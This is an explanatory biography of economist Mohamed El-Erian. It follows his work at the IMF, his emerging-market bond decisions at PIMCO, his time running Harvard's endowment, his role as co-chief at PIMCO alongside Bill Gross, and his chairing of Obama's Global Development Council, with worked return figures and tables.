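# Mohamed El-Erian's career, from the IMF and PIMCO to Queens' College, Cambridge

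## Education, the IMF and emerging-market bonds, 1977 to 2005

Mohamed El-Erian (born 1958) is an Egyptian-American economist and investor. From 1983 to 1997 he worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews its members' economies. After working briefly at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney in London, he joined PIMCO, a large Californian bond manager, in 1999. There he managed investments in emerging-market bonds, the tradable debt of middle-income and developing countries. He managed Harvard University's endowment in 2006 and 2007, then returned to lead PIMCO until 2014. Since then he has advised PIMCO's German owner, the insurer Allianz, taught at the Wharton School in Philadelphia and headed Queens' College, Cambridge (2020 to 2025). Investors and officials follow his opinions partly because he dealt with indebted countries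 as an official and later decided whether to lend them billions of dollars of his clients' money. He also reaches a wider public through his columns for Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

### Cambridge, Oxford and Washington

El-Erian, the son of an Egyptian diplomat, entered Cambridge in 1977 as a scholar in economics. Andy Cosh and Ajit Singh taught him there, according to Queens' College, which he later headed. Haine recounts in *Cambridge University shaped Mohamed El-Erian's illustrious career and now he's giving back* that El-Erian, at the start of his second year, told Cosh that his first year had gone well, and Cosh replied that he could and should do much better. El-Erian graduated in 1980 with first-class honours.

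He took an MPhil and a DPhil in economics at Oxford. *PIMCO's El-Erian Handles $7 Billion; Dodged Argentina*, a 2002 newspaper profile by Vyas, dates both degrees to 1983, though other biographies put the doctorate in 1985, after he had started work. He had meant to become an academic, but he told Haine that after his father's sudden death he needed a better-paid job to help his mother support his young sister.

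He joined the IMF in August 1983 through its training programme for economists. According to its official history, the IMF divides its country work among regional departments. Their economists visit member countries, examine the budget, exchange rate and foreign debt, and negotiate conditions when a government asks for a loan. El-Erian worked on programmes in Latin America, Asia, Africa and eastern Europe, and took part in talks with Mexico during its 1987 debt troubles.

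Latin American debt was a major problem of the 1980s. Commercial banks had lent heavily to the region in the 1970s, and when Mexico ran out of money to service its loans in 1982, ordinary lending nearly stopped. For years afterwards, the banks postponed repayments and supplied "concerted" new money, to which each bank contributed in proportion to its existing loans because none would have lent alone. The Brady plan, which the US Treasury launched in 1989, reduced this debt by having banks exchange their loans for tradable bonds on which the countries owed less principal or interest.

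El-Erian wrote two IMF working papers about what followed, both dated August 1991. *Mexico's External Debt and the Return to Voluntary Capital Market Financing* traced how Mexico had moved from rescheduling its bank loans to reducing them in market transactions. He argued that these reductions and the government's sustained economic policies had helped to bring back lenders who were under no pressure to lend. *The Restoration of Latin America's Access to Voluntary Capital Market Financing* reviewed the terms on which several countries had raised voluntary financing over the previous two years and the conditions that had made it possible. He noted that the sums were still small and the borrowers few.

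Capital inflows to Latin America grew from about $8 billion a year in the late 1980s to $24 billion in 1990 and $40 billion in 1991, according to IMF figures cited in Bacha's *Latin America's reentry into private financial markets*. Calvo, Leiderman and Reinhart (1994), in *Capital Inflows to Latin America*, cited the journal version of El-Erian's paper for the view that the return to the markets was welcome, and added that the region's policymakers also worried about the inflows. Mexico then fell into a new crisis at the end of 1994. El-Erian's two papers explain how a country regains access to lenders, but as a bond investor he would have to judge whether it would keep that access.

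Stanley Fischer, the IMF's first deputy managing director, helped El-Erian rise inside the institution by making him his first chief of staff. Fischer later told Euromoney that El-Erian had been superb in the role (*Pimco's Mohamed El-Erian*, September 2003). El-Erian was a deputy director from 1995 to 1997, according to InvestmentNews' *Mohamed El-Erian named president of Queens' College at Cambridge University* (2019). An IMF deputy director is second in rank in a department, after its director, and helps supervise the country teams and review their work. The post is well below that of the deputy managing directors, who help run the whole institution. By his own account, El-Erian was the youngest deputy director at the time. He worked mainly in the Middle East department, and a November 1997 paper on attracting foreign investment to Arab countries dates from those years.

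### From London to PIMCO

In January 1998 El-Erian moved to Salomon Smith Barney to lead its economic research on emerging markets. He told Haine he wanted to understand "the plumbing of the international economy". An investment bank's research head advises clients who trade bonds but manages no money. The timing was still instructive, because Russia defaulted that August and many investors fled emerging markets. He stayed sixteen months, according to Harvard Magazine's *El-Erian for the Endowment* (2006).

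PIMCO approached him through a headhunter in late 1998 and hired him the following spring as an executive vice president and senior fund manager. He was 40 and had never run a bond fund. Euromoney reported that the firm was then replacing generalists with specialists, and emerging markets were the most volatile of its specialities. By the end of 1999 he was a managing director.

Two people ranked above El-Erian at PIMCO, the chief executive, Bill Thompson, and the chief investment officer, Bill Gross. Gross was responsible for the firm's portfolio decisions and chaired the committee where El-Erian and a few colleagues settled its general view of the economy. Within his own field, El-Erian was free to make his own decisions. Paul McCulley, another senior manager, told Euromoney that nobody at PIMCO had more discretion. McCulley was praising a colleague, but his comment is relevant to who deserves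 credit for what came next.

The bonds he bought and sold were promises to pay. A government that issues a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 and a 10% coupon promises $10 a year and the $100 at the end. If investors begin to doubt that promise and the price drops to $80, a new buyer still collects $10 a year, now 12.5% of the price, and gains another $20 at the end if the government pays in full. Together, these give an annual return, or yield, of nearly 14%. The yield therefore rises as the price falls, and the gap between a country's yield and that of US government bonds, called the spread, is a rough measure of investors' doubts.

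In an article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2000), based on a talk he gave that February, El-Erian described how quickly those doubts could shift. The average spread for emerging markets fell from about 13 percentage points early in 1999 to around 8 a year later, and the index of their bonds gained 28% in twelve months. Default, a borrower's failure to make a payment it owes, was still a real danger. Like Russia before them, Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Pakistan and Ukraine had recently either defaulted or swapped their bonds for others that paid creditors less.

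Clients judge a bond manager against a benchmark, a market index that represents what they could have earned without the manager. El-Erian's benchmark was the J.P. Morgan Emerging Markets Bond Index Plus. This type of index weights countries by the market value of their bonds, so the heaviest borrowers get the most weight. A manager is "overweight" in a country when the fund holds more of its bonds than the index does, and "underweight" when it holds less. Apart from costs and the choice of particular bonds within a country, only these differences can make the fund do better or worse than the index.

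### Argentina

Early in 2000, El-Erian held $2 billion of Argentine bonds, about a third of the money he managed, because of the country's reforms and fast growth in the early 1990s. He then sold because of a long recession, growing debt, large budget deficits and fading political will in Buenos Aires to continue unpopular measures, he told Vyas. Argentina had also tied its peso to the dollar by law, so it could not devalue to revive its exports. El-Erian concluded that the government lacked the means to carry out its reforms.

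Accounts differ on when he sold. Vyas says he sold nearly two years before the default of December 2001. A Financial Times retrospective, which Euro2day's *A guide to El-Erian's investment record* reproduces, dates the sale to 1999 but also to less than two years before the default, which is hard to reconcile. He more likely sold in early 2000.

His public remarks from that time were milder than the trade. In the February 2000 talk, he said it was still unclear whether Argentina, Russia and Turkey could sustain sound policies. He did not clearly forecast Argentina's collapse, and Russia, which he had grouped with it, went on to have the best-performing bonds in the index. The evidence for his foresight is that he sold all his Argentine bonds and stayed out.

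Holding no Argentine bonds was a large bet because Argentina made up about 20% of the index, the figure El-Erian gave ThinkAdvisor in October 2001. The effect of leaving out a country equals its weight in the index multiplied by the difference between the return on everything else and the return on its bonds. If Argentina had recovered and its bonds had returned 30% in a year when the rest of the index returned 10%, the index would have gained 14%. A fund that held no Argentine bonds but otherwise matched the index would have gained 10%, trailing by 4 points.

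Argentina did not recover. By the end of August 2001, El-Erian told ThinkAdvisor, the index was up 3.9% for the year, Argentine bonds were down 18.4% and his fund was up 17.6%. If Argentina's weight stayed at 20%, the return on the rest of the index, r, follows from

0.20 × (−18.4) + 0.80 × r = 3.9,

which gives r of about 9.5%. For the whole year, Vyas reports a gain of 28% after fees for the fund against a loss of about 1% for the index. EMTA, the trade association for emerging-market debt, supplies the missing pieces in its annual report: Argentine bonds lost 67% in 2001, and the index without them returned 20%.

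| | January to August 2001 | All of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | +3.9% | about −1% |
| Argentine bonds | −18.4% | −67% |
| Index without Argentina | about +9.5% | +20% |
| El-Erian's fund | +17.6% | +28% |
| Fund's lead over the index | 13.7 points | about 29 points |
| Lead from holding no Argentina | about 5.6 points | about 21 points |
| Lead from other choices | about 8 points | about 8 points |

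So leaving out Argentina explains only part of the lead, about two fifths of it up to August and around 70% over the full year, once the bonds had collapsed. The figure for the first eight months is approximate, because index weights move with prices. If the 20% was Argentina's weight at the end of August, after its bonds had already fallen, its weight at the start of the year must have been nearer 25%. In that case, the rest of the index gained about 11.5% over the eight months, and leaving out Argentina explains a little over half of the lead.

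Either way, the several points that remain came from what the fund did own. Russian bonds returned 56% that year, so a manager with a large holding of them could have made up much of the difference.

By the time Argentina defaulted, most investors were pessimistic about it. EMTA cites a J.P. Morgan survey, taken three weeks before the default, in which 81% of 172 investment firms were underweight in Argentina and 48% considered themselves significantly so. El-Erian had sold earlier and had sold everything. Institutional Investor later described him as nearly alone among major bond investors in having no exposure when the default came. Selling so early could have cost him almost two years of Argentina's high interest payments, but Vyas reports that the fund beat the index in every quarter of his first three years, so the early exit seems not to have hurt it.

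### Brazil and the 2002 election

El-Erian made the opposite decision in Brazil in 2002, buying bonds as rivals sold. Argentina's default had "complicated the debt and financial situation in Brazil", according to ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, and investors feared that the left-wing candidate for president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, would default as well. Euromoney's *Pimco reassesses emerging markets approach* describes El-Erian as heavily overweight in Brazil both before and after the election. Lula won and cut spending and the deficit, and the bonds rose. Ablan and Parra-Bernal (2014), in *Pimco's bad bets on emerging markets add to firm's troubles*, call the purchase daring and highly profitable, and say it helped make El-Erian's reputation and PIMCO's in this market.

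The Brazil bet was probably smaller and more cautious than its fame suggests. Euromoney's profile gives the fund's holdings at the start of August 2003, ten months after the vote. Brazil made up 22.9% of the fund against 17.7% of the index, a difference of 5.2 points. Most of the holding was in bonds with an average of only 18 months to maturity, a position a manager can exit quickly. Tunisia was a larger overweight, at 6.2% of the fund against 0.3% of the index. El-Erian may have held much more Brazilian debt in the autumn of 2002, but measured by the difference from the index, the Argentine decision was about four times the size of the August 2003 Brazil position.

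In the same snapshot, he held nothing in 12 of the index's 32 countries, including Turkey (5.2% of the index) and Venezuela (3.7%), and so had missed strong rallies in both. El-Erian spoke of an obsession with "black-hole risk", the danger of losing most of the money put into a position. McCulley said El-Erian would back a country if its finances were improving and official lenders stood ready to support it, but left it to others to bet on a rescue alone. Brazil passed that test in 2002, whereas Argentina had failed it. Willingness to hold a lot of Brazil was not enough by itself, since PIMCO's later managers did so too and fell behind their benchmark, according to ThinkAdvisor's *PIMCO Dethroned as Emerging-Market Bond King* (2015).

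### The power of a large buyer

El-Erian's success attracted money, and by 2003 he managed around $11 billion, more than three times as much as his nearest competitor by Euromoney's count. This gave him influence over the people who sold the bonds, and he used it openly. In January 2002 Brazil issued a ten-year bond that fell three points in a day. El-Erian, who had not bought any, blamed the banks for selling 30% of it to a single hedge fund, which resold at once. He then boycotted Salomon Smith Barney, one of the two lead banks and his former employer, for most of the following year. When governments asked, he also told them which banks to avoid if they wanted PIMCO to buy their bonds. He was rumoured to be responsible for much of Salomon's fall in the 2002 rankings of emerging-market banks.

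When he did buy, he insisted on receiving his whole order or nothing. In Euromoney's example, a fund that ordered $500 million of bonds and received only $200 million could not find the rest in the market afterwards, and few bond sales could lose a $500 million order without the price falling. In July 2003 he objected to a sale of long-dated Colombian bonds that the bank CSFB was arranging. He sold his holding while the deal was under way, and the price plunged. His clients benefited because the bonds went on to lose 15 points, though Euromoney judged that his selling had made little difference in the long run.

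He argued in his defence that badly run sales hurt the borrower too. The failed Brazilian issue, he said, had soured the market for the country's debt for months and made its finances shakier. Bankers replied that they could see no difference between the conduct he demanded of them and whatever would raise the value of his own portfolio. The Los Angeles Times' *Pimco Exec Is Lured to Harvard* reports a related complaint. He advised some developing countries on their debt sales, and critics said that this skewed deals in his favour. A long-term holder and a borrowing government both gain from an orderly market, but when a new bond goes on sale the holder wants a high yield and the government a low one, so advice on the yield from the largest buyer could hardly be neutral, even if it was good.

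PIMCO's size also helps explain his returns. Traders offered the firm large blocks of bonds below the market price. It also earned money by lending out bonds it meant to keep and by supplying cash when other buyers had gone. A smaller manager with the same views on Argentina and Brazil could not have done all of this.

### The record to 2005

The fund performed strongly over El-Erian's first period at PIMCO. Institutional Investor gives it an annualised return of 18% from March 2000 to September 2005. In late 2004, ThinkAdvisor's *Emerging Market Debt Pays Off* put its five-year return at 20.6% a year, against 16.1% for the average emerging-market bond fund. Most of that return came from the market, where prices were still low after the Russian crisis when he took over. The 4.5 points a year above the average are a better measure of what El-Erian and his team added, and they compound into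 a large sum over five years.

Relatively few of the fund's investors were in it in 2001, when El-Erian's success with Argentina made its reputation. At the beginning of 2002 the retail fund held only $121 million, although he managed several billion more for institutions. By October 2005 it held $2.9 billion, most of which had arrived after 2001.

His results were less impressive outside his speciality. From about 2002 he also ran a general bond fund of about $1.6 billion, one of half a dozen that PIMCO had given to its senior managers. After a year it ranked in the middle of that group, usually behind Gross's fund. His responsibilities still grew, and by the time he left he oversaw the mortgage, corporate bond and money market desks, according to FONDAD's *Mohamed El-Erian*. He had also started to move PIMCO into bonds that developing countries issue in their own currencies. His successors,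 Michael Gomez and Curtis Mewbourne, came from his team and made those bonds the core of the business.

Harvard announced in October 2005 that it had chosen El-Erian to run its endowment. At the time, he was responsible for more than $28 billion of emerging-market debt, according to Harvard Gazette's *Mohamed El-Erian named HMC president, CEO* (2005). According to a Bloomberg report reposted in infoproc's *El-Erian to run Harvard endowment* (2005), his fund had returned 19% a year over five years, beating 90% of its competitors, but had gained 10% over the latest twelve months, trailing 69% of them.

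## Running Harvard's endowment and PIMCO, 2006 to 2014

An endowment is donated money that a university invests, spending part of it each year and keeping the rest for later generations. Harvard's consists of about 11,000 funds, many of which donors have restricted to a purpose such as a professorship, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard endowment posts strong positive return* (2007). In the year to June 2006 it supplied $933 million, almost a third of the university's income. To cover these payments and keep up with inflation, the investments have to return 8.25% a year over the long run, according to Harvard Magazine's *Money-Management Makeover* (2006).

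Harvard Management Company (HMC), a subsidiary of the university, invests Harvard's endowment. Its board approves a target mix of shares, bonds, property and other assets, called the Policy Portfolio. HMC's benchmark is the return this mix would have earned if each part had matched its market. The head of HMC can try to beat the benchmark and propose changes to the mix, but the university decides how much to spend.

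### Rebuilding HMC

El-Erian took over Harvard Management Company (HMC) in mid-February 2006. Jack Meyer, who had run HMC for 15 years, had left the previous September to found a hedge fund, Convexity. More than 30 colleagues went with him, including the whole bond team and the heads of risk management, operations and technology. Pay had been a major source of conflict. HMC had to publish its best-paid managers' earnings, and students, staff and alumni protested when the top five received about $100 million in one year. The bond team had earned more than 20% a year on US bonds over five years, more than twice the market's return. After it left, HMC put about a quarter of the money into holdings that tracked the market.

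El-Erian decided to rebuild the internal teams rather than hand everything to outside firms, which already managed about half the endowment. He told Harvard Magazine that managing money internally cost half as much and let HMC see its positions promptly. Harvard could also invest for longer than most investors and borrow cheaply, and he did not want to pass those advantages to outsiders. He hired new heads for US bonds, foreign bonds and currencies, recruited Mark Taborsky from Stanford's endowment to oversee the outside managers, and created the post of chief compliance officer. By August 2007 the internal teams covered five areas, and he told The Harvard Crimson (2007) that the transition was complete.

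He also changed what the endowment owned. The target mixes below come from Harvard University's *Financial Report to the Board of Overseers of Harvard College* (2006), which includes his first annual report on HMC.

| Share of the Policy Portfolio | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 15% | 12% |
| Shares in other rich countries | 10% | 11% |
| Emerging-market shares | 5% | 8% |
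| Private equity | 13% | 13% |
| Commodities, property and other real assets | 29% | 31% |
| Bonds | 21% | 13% |
| Hedge funds and special situations | 12% | 17% |
| Cash | −5% | −5% |

The negative cash figure means that HMC borrowed to invest slightly more than it had, a practice that began under Meyer. The largest change was the cut in bonds, a surprising choice for a bond manager. HMC had already made part of the move into foreign shares before it set the new target. At the end of June 2006, it held about 8% of its money in emerging-market shares.

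El-Erian expected economies and markets to move together more often, so that owning many kinds of asset would give less protection. He therefore had HMC look for "fat tail" insurance, meaning contracts that pay out only after an unusually large fall. These contracts are cheap because they usually expire worthless, so the buyer gives up a little return in most years to limit losses in a very bad one. For example, if a share index stands at 100 and then drops to 60, a contract that covers losses below 80 pays 20.

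### The 23% year

Harvard's financial year runs from July to June, so fiscal 2007 was the only full year that El-Erian managed. HMC earned 23.0% after costs that year, against 17.2% for its benchmark. The 5.8-percentage-point difference was worth about $1.7 billion. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Endowment* (2007), HMC had beaten its benchmark by more in only three years since 1971.

The endowment itself grew by 19.5%, from $29.2 billion to $34.9 billion. Harvard University's accounts allow the step from one percentage to the other:

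| | Amount | Share of opening value |
|---|---|---|
| Investment return | +$6.50 billion | +22.2% |
| Gifts | +$0.28 billion | +1.0% |
| Paid out for operations | −$1.04 billion | −3.6% |
| Transfers and other changes | −$0.04 billion | −0.1% |
| Growth | +$5.69 billion | +19.5% |

The dollar return was 22.2% of the endowment's opening value, slightly below the 23% earned by money that stayed in the pool all year. It was lower because Harvard withdrew some money during the year to pay its bills, and a small part of the endowment, such as donors' pledges, was outside the pool.

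About three quarters of HMC's 23% return came from the markets. US shares returned 20.6% that year, and HMC's emerging-market shares returned 44%. Stanford also earned 23%, and Yale earned 28%. HMC beat its benchmark by 5.8 points, which is a better measure of what its managers added. That figure excludes any gain from El-Erian's changes to the asset mix, because those changes also altered the benchmark. For example, moving 3% of the fund from bonds that returned about 6% into shares that returned 44% would have added about 1.1 points.

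El-Erian deserves only part of the credit for the 5.8 points. He attributed them to the new internal teams, to daily decisions that cushioned several sharp market falls, and to the billions of dollars he had moved among outside managers. But HMC had trained and backed some of those managers, including those at Meyer's Convexity, before he came.

El-Erian himself was cautious about the result. In his August 2007 letter, quoted in Salmon's *Harvard Gets It Right Again* (2007), he wrote that it was prudent to see the year's performance as partly a "windfall gain". He expected markets to fall back, and said the only question was how far, how widely and for how long. *Getting and Spending* (Harvard Magazine, 2007) reports that the university, by contrast, raised its annual spending target from 4.5–5% of the endowment to 5–5.5%.

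### Sowood

By the time he wrote the letter, HMC had suffered a large loss on its investment in the hedge fund Sowood. Jeffrey Larson, a former HMC manager, had founded Sowood in 2004 with several hundred million dollars from Harvard. He bought companies' senior debt, which they must repay first, and bet against their junior debt and shares. He expected that if the companies got into trouble, his gains on the bets would offset his losses on the senior debt.

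Larson had borrowed about $18 billion on top of investors' $3 billion, according to *Harvard Has a Cold*, a critical history of HMC in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer. His assets were therefore seven times his investors' money, so a net loss of 5% on the assets would wipe out 35% of that money. In late July 2007 senior debt fell sharply, and shares did not fall with it. Lenders demanded more collateral, and Larson had to sell into a falling market. He asked HMC for new money or a line of credit. El-Erian refused, and Larson sold what was left to another hedge fund, Citadel.

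Harvard lost about $350 million, or 1% of the endowment. El-Erian disclosed that the endowment had still gained 0.4% in July, when US shares fell 3.1%, and credited his hedges in part. The loss fell in fiscal 2008, so the 23% does not include it.

HMC made the original investment under Meyer, but El-Erian had been in charge for 17 months and had left the money there. He had warned that HMC could see less of the risks that outside managers took, and this proved true of Sowood. Chief Investment Officer criticises him for changing little about HMC's approach to such funds afterwards. It also reports that Citadel later profited from Sowood's assets, so a rescue might have paid off, although HMC would have had to invest more while prices were still falling.

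### Credit and blame after he left

On 11 September 2007, three weeks after announcing the 23% return, Harvard said that El-Erian would go back to PIMCO at the end of the year. He said he wanted to be closer to his family in southern California. Jay Light, a member of HMC's board, said there had been no serious disagreements and that the board would have preferred El-Erian to stay. Robert Kaplan took over as acting head in November, and Jane Mendillo became president in July 2008.

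| Fiscal year | HMC's return | Benchmark | Who ran HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 16.7% | 13.0% | Meyer, an interim chief, then El-Erian for the last four and a half months |
| 2007 | 23.0% | 17.2% | El-Erian |
| 2008 | 8.6% | 6.9% | El-Erian until November, then Kaplan |
| 2009 | −27.3% | −25.2% | Mendillo |

In fiscal 2008, when US shares fell 13%, HMC still made money. Harvard Magazine (2008) reports that the teams El-Erian had hired performed well and that fears of disruption after his departure had not come true. The next year, the endowment shrank from $36.9 billion to $26.0 billion, and HMC lost more than the typical large fund, which returned −18.2%, according to Harvard Magazine (2009). Universities that invested similarly did almost as badly. The Harvard Crimson reported that Yale's endowment fell 25% and Stanford's 27%.

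Chief Investment Officer calls El-Erian's cut in bonds "masterfully ill-timed" and says it left Harvard "impossibly exposed". The timing was poor, but HMC's results for fiscal 2009 suggest that the direct cost was modest. The eight points he took out of bonds went mostly into hedge funds (five points) and real assets (two), with a net one point going into shares. Bonds lost 4.1% in fiscal 2009, hedge funds 18.6%, real assets 37.7% and listed shares 28.3%. Had the eight points stayed in bonds, the saving would have been roughly

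0.05 × 14.5 + 0.02 × 33.6 + 0.01 × 24.2 ≈ 1.6 points.

That is about $600 million of the roughly $10 billion loss. The estimate leaves out one advantage of bonds, that HMC could have sold them quickly when it needed cash.

The shortage of cash did much of the harm. By June 2008, HMC had committed to invest another $11 billion or so in private-equity and similar funds, which were now returning little cash. Such commitments usually run for several years, so they probably built up under more than one head of HMC. Meyer had led the move into assets that are hard to sell, and El-Erian did not reverse it.

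Harvard also lost money outside the endowment. The university pools the cash of its schools and departments, pays them modest interest and uses the money for everyday bills. For years it had invested most of this cash alongside the endowment because the returns were much higher. In fiscal 2009 the cash pool lost $1.8 billion. Harvard had to borrow heavily at the same time, partly because it also needed about $500 million to end interest-rate contracts that had lost value.

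Healy (2009) reports in *Harvard ignored warnings about investments*, a Boston Globe investigation, that Meyer had argued against investing the cash this way at least once a year. She reports that El-Erian repeated the warning to Lawrence Summers, Harvard's president, and to financial staff and board members. "Mohamed was having a heart attack," one former financial executive told her. Summers had wanted to invest all of the cash, but colleagues had persuaded him to limit it to 80%.

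El-Erian and Summers overlapped for less than five months. Summers announced his resignation a few days after El-Erian arrived and had left by July 2006. El-Erian stayed for more than another year, while the policy continued. Healy places El-Erian's warnings before Summers's departure. She does not report how hard he pressed the interim president, Derek Bok, who told her that he had concentrated on academic matters. She also relies mostly on anonymous sources, but several people described the warnings, which fit what El-Erian was saying publicly about risk.

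The decision was not his to make. Harvard's treasurer, James Rothenberg, said responsibility did not "sit with a single individual" and that the governing board, the financial staff and he had all played a part, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard financial losses extend beyond the endowment* (2010). Harvard began to withdraw the cash only in March 2008 and had taken out $250 million before the markets seized up. Its chief financial officer, Daniel Shore, defended the policy in the Harvard Gazette's *Q&A on Harvard's financial report* (2009), saying the pool was still worth much more than it would have been if Harvard had invested it cautiously all along.

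### Two jobs at PIMCO

In September 2007, PIMCO announced that El-Erian would take two newly created posts in January 2008, as co-chief executive with Bill Thompson and co-chief investment officer with the firm's founder, Bill Gross. According to ThinkAdvisor (2007), Thompson stressed that neither he nor Gross planned to step down, and that PIMCO's managing directors had just elected them both for five more years. The Orange County Business Journal's *El-Erian Returning to Pimco Alongside Gross* nevertheless described El-Erian as next in line to run the firm alone.

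ThinkAdvisor's *El-Erian Named Sole CEO of PIMCO* (2008) reported that Thompson had decided to retire at the end of 2008 and that El-Erian would become sole chief executive while remaining co-chief investment officer. Later biographies that call him simply PIMCO's CEO are correct for 2009 to 2014, but they omit the year he shared that post and his role as co-chief investment officer throughout.

El-Erian's shared post matters for judging his record. As chief executive, he was responsible for staff, clients, new offices and new products, but he had to agree investment decisions with Gross. Gross was PIMCO's founder and best-known employee, had more than three decades of results behind him, and personally ran the Total Return fund, which held $129 billion in mid-2008.

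### From $700 billion to $2 trillion

PIMCO managed $693 billion in June 2007, according to American Banker's *Exec Returning to Pimco in New Role*. The total had grown to $829 billion by June 2008, six months after El-Erian's return. It reached about $2 trillion at the end of 2012 and was slightly lower when he resigned.

Part of the increase came from a change in what PIMCO counted. From March 2012 it included money it managed for companies owned by its parent, Allianz, and its reported assets rose from $1.36 trillion to $1.77 trillion in one quarter. Without the Allianz money, the total at the end of 2012 was around $1.6 trillion.

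Rising markets explain another part of the growth. US bonds returned roughly 40% between mid-2007 and the end of 2012, which would have turned $693 billion into a little under $1 trillion without any new client money. That leaves about $600 billion to be explained by new client money, the gains on it and any returns above the market's. The estimate is rough, because PIMCO also invested outside the United States and clients withdrew some of their gains.

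Most of the new money went into bonds as investors were leaving shares after the financial crisis. PIMCO's forecast of long, weak growth, which it called the New Normal, suited their caution. Gross's fund also performed very well in 2009. El-Erian can take credit for running the firm without a serious breakdown as it absorbed so much money, and for representing it to governments and large institutions. But much of the money would probably have come under another chief executive.

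In 2013, interest rates rose after the Federal Reserve signalled that it would buy fewer bonds. The Total Return fund lost about 2%, and its investors went from adding money to withdrawing some $40 billion.

### Beyond bonds

PIMCO depended on bonds, whose prices could not rise for ever, so El-Erian tried to make it a manager of all kinds of investment. In 2009 he hired Neel Kashkari, who had run the US government's bank rescue programme, to build a business in shares. PIMCO opened its first actively managed share funds the next year, but they remained small compared with its bond funds. Kashkari left in early 2013, and PIMCO closed some of the share funds in 2015.

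The Global Multi-Asset fund, which began in October 2008 and which El-Erian managed with colleagues, was closer to his own ideas. Like his plan for Harvard, it combined shares, bonds and commodities from around the world with insurance against severe market falls. It did poorly. In 2013 it lost money while shares in rich countries returned about 25%, and it trailed most comparable funds.

Insurance of this kind costs money in every year without a crash, and shares rose for most of the fund's life, so some lag was to be expected. That does not excuse the fund's outright loss in 2013, when its holdings in emerging markets and other assets fell. The fund is the clearest test of El-Erian as an investor during these years because he was one of its named managers. He had earlier succeeded by choosing among countries' bonds, as when he sold Argentina's before its default, but he did not repeat that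 success across all markets.

### The resignation

On 21 January 2014 PIMCO and Allianz announced that El-Erian would leave his posts in mid-March and stay with Allianz as an adviser. Douglas Hodge, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. Gross stayed on as the sole chief investment officer, and PIMCO gave him deputies, two at first and six within weeks.

El-Erian said little about his reasons at the time. Later that year he wrote in the magazine Worth that his daughter had given him a list of 22 events he had missed because of work, which had made him reconsider how he lived. Family had also been his stated reason for leaving Harvard.

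The Wall Street Journal gave a different explanation for El-Erian's departure in February 2014, reporting that he and Gross had argued in front of colleagues in 2013. Gross pointed to his 41 years of investment results and asked what El-Erian had to show, and El-Erian answered that he was tired of cleaning up after him, according to the report. The paper described Gross as a domineering manager who disliked being contradicted. The two explanations are compatible, since a man working very long hours may be more willing to give them up if he is also at odds with his partner.

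Gross gave differing accounts of why El-Erian left. In March he told Reuters that El-Erian was trying to undermine him and had been behind the Journal's article, although PIMCO denied that he had said El-Erian wrote it. In April he told Bloomberg that he did not know why El-Erian had gone, and that El-Erian's only explanation had been that he was not the man to take PIMCO forward. When Gross sued PIMCO in 2015, he described a dispute over strategy in which he wanted to keep to bonds and low fees, while El-Erian and others favoured riskier and more expensive products. That account fits the move into shares, but Gross was seeking $200 million from the firm when he gave it. PIMCO settled the case in 2017 for a reported $81 million.

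Gross left for Janus, a much smaller firm, on 26 September 2014. Hodge said that Gross and PIMCO's leaders had come to disagree fundamentally about how to take PIMCO forward. El-Erian had left six months earlier, so Gross's conflicts at PIMCO cannot have been only with him.

PIMCO had spent six years preparing El-Erian to succeed Gross, but El-Erian left first. Daniel Ivascyn, one of the deputies appointed after El-Erian's resignation, became group chief investment officer on the day Gross left. Clients still withdrew about $50 billion from the Total Return fund in September and October.

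## Government adviser, college president and professor since 2012

In December 2012, while El-Erian was still running PIMCO, President Barack Obama made him chair of the Global Development Council, a new group of outside advisers on how the United States helps poorer countries. Most of the posts he has taken since have required him to advise or persuade people rather than decide for them.

### The Global Development Council

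The White House's *Executive Order 13600* (2012) allowed the president to appoint up to 12 people from outside government to the Council. They served two-year terms and received travel expenses but no pay. The secretaries of state, defence and the treasury and the heads of two aid agencies were non-voting members. As chair, El-Erian called the meetings, set the agenda and directed the work. The Council had no authority over any agency or its spending, and it would end after two years unless the president renewed it, as Obama did.

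The council had ten outside members by April 2014, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with the Global Development Council*. They included the venture capitalist Alan Patricof; Smita Singh, formerly of the Hewlett Foundation; and Esther Duflo, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for her experiments on anti-poverty programmes. James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey was vice-chair.

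The Council cancelled two public meetings in 2013, according to the Center for Global Development's *US Global Development Council Finally Weighs In … with An Excellent Blueprint* (2014). The Center is a Washington research institute, and the Council's work included several of its ideas. The Council held its first public meeting in April 2014, a month after El-Erian left PIMCO, and the members met Obama afterwards.

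The President's Global Development Council set out its advice in the seven-page *Beyond Business as Usual* (2014). It wanted a development finance bank, built from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC) and similar programmes at other agencies. OPIC lent to and insured American companies that invested in developing countries, but it had so few staff that it used only about 55% of its $29 billion limit. The council also wanted agencies to pay for results, such as the immunisation rate a programme reached instead of the number of health workers it trained. To produce more food without clearing forests, it proposed restoring large tracts of degraded land, including 600 million acres of former farmland. It described this area as roughly twice the size of Ohio, but 600 million acres is about twenty times the size of the state. It also asked Obama to hold a White House conference on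 development within 18 months.

The BUILD Act, which became law on 5 October 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *BUILD Act*), eventually created the bank as the US International Development Finance Corporation. El-Erian deserves only a little of the credit. Huie (2022), in *CGD and the Creation of a New US International Development Finance Corporation*, traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Todd Moss and Ben Leo of the Center for Global Development. Singh, who sat on the Center's board, brought it to the Council.

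Obama's plans to merge agencies had stalled in disputes between departments. His successor, Donald Trump, proposed closing OPIC in his first budget, and that remained the plan until an official on his National Security Council built a coalition around Moss and Leo's outline. Brookings' *A Welcome Boost to the US Development Agenda* had urged the Council's members to see the proposal through Congress themselves. In Huie's account, Moss and Leo did much of the persuading, and between them they testified to Congress six times. Huie was a consultant to the Center when she wrote this and had worked on the campaign for the bank, so she may overstate the Center's part. Still, Moss and Leo published their paper three years before the Council reported.

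Obama held the conference in July 2016, 27 months after the Council had asked for it. It produced few big announcements apart from his signing of a food security law, according to Devex's *President Obama takes 'victory lap' at global development summit*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) for the event lists the administration's achievements at length. It has one sentence on the Council and doesn't credit the Council with any particular recommendation.

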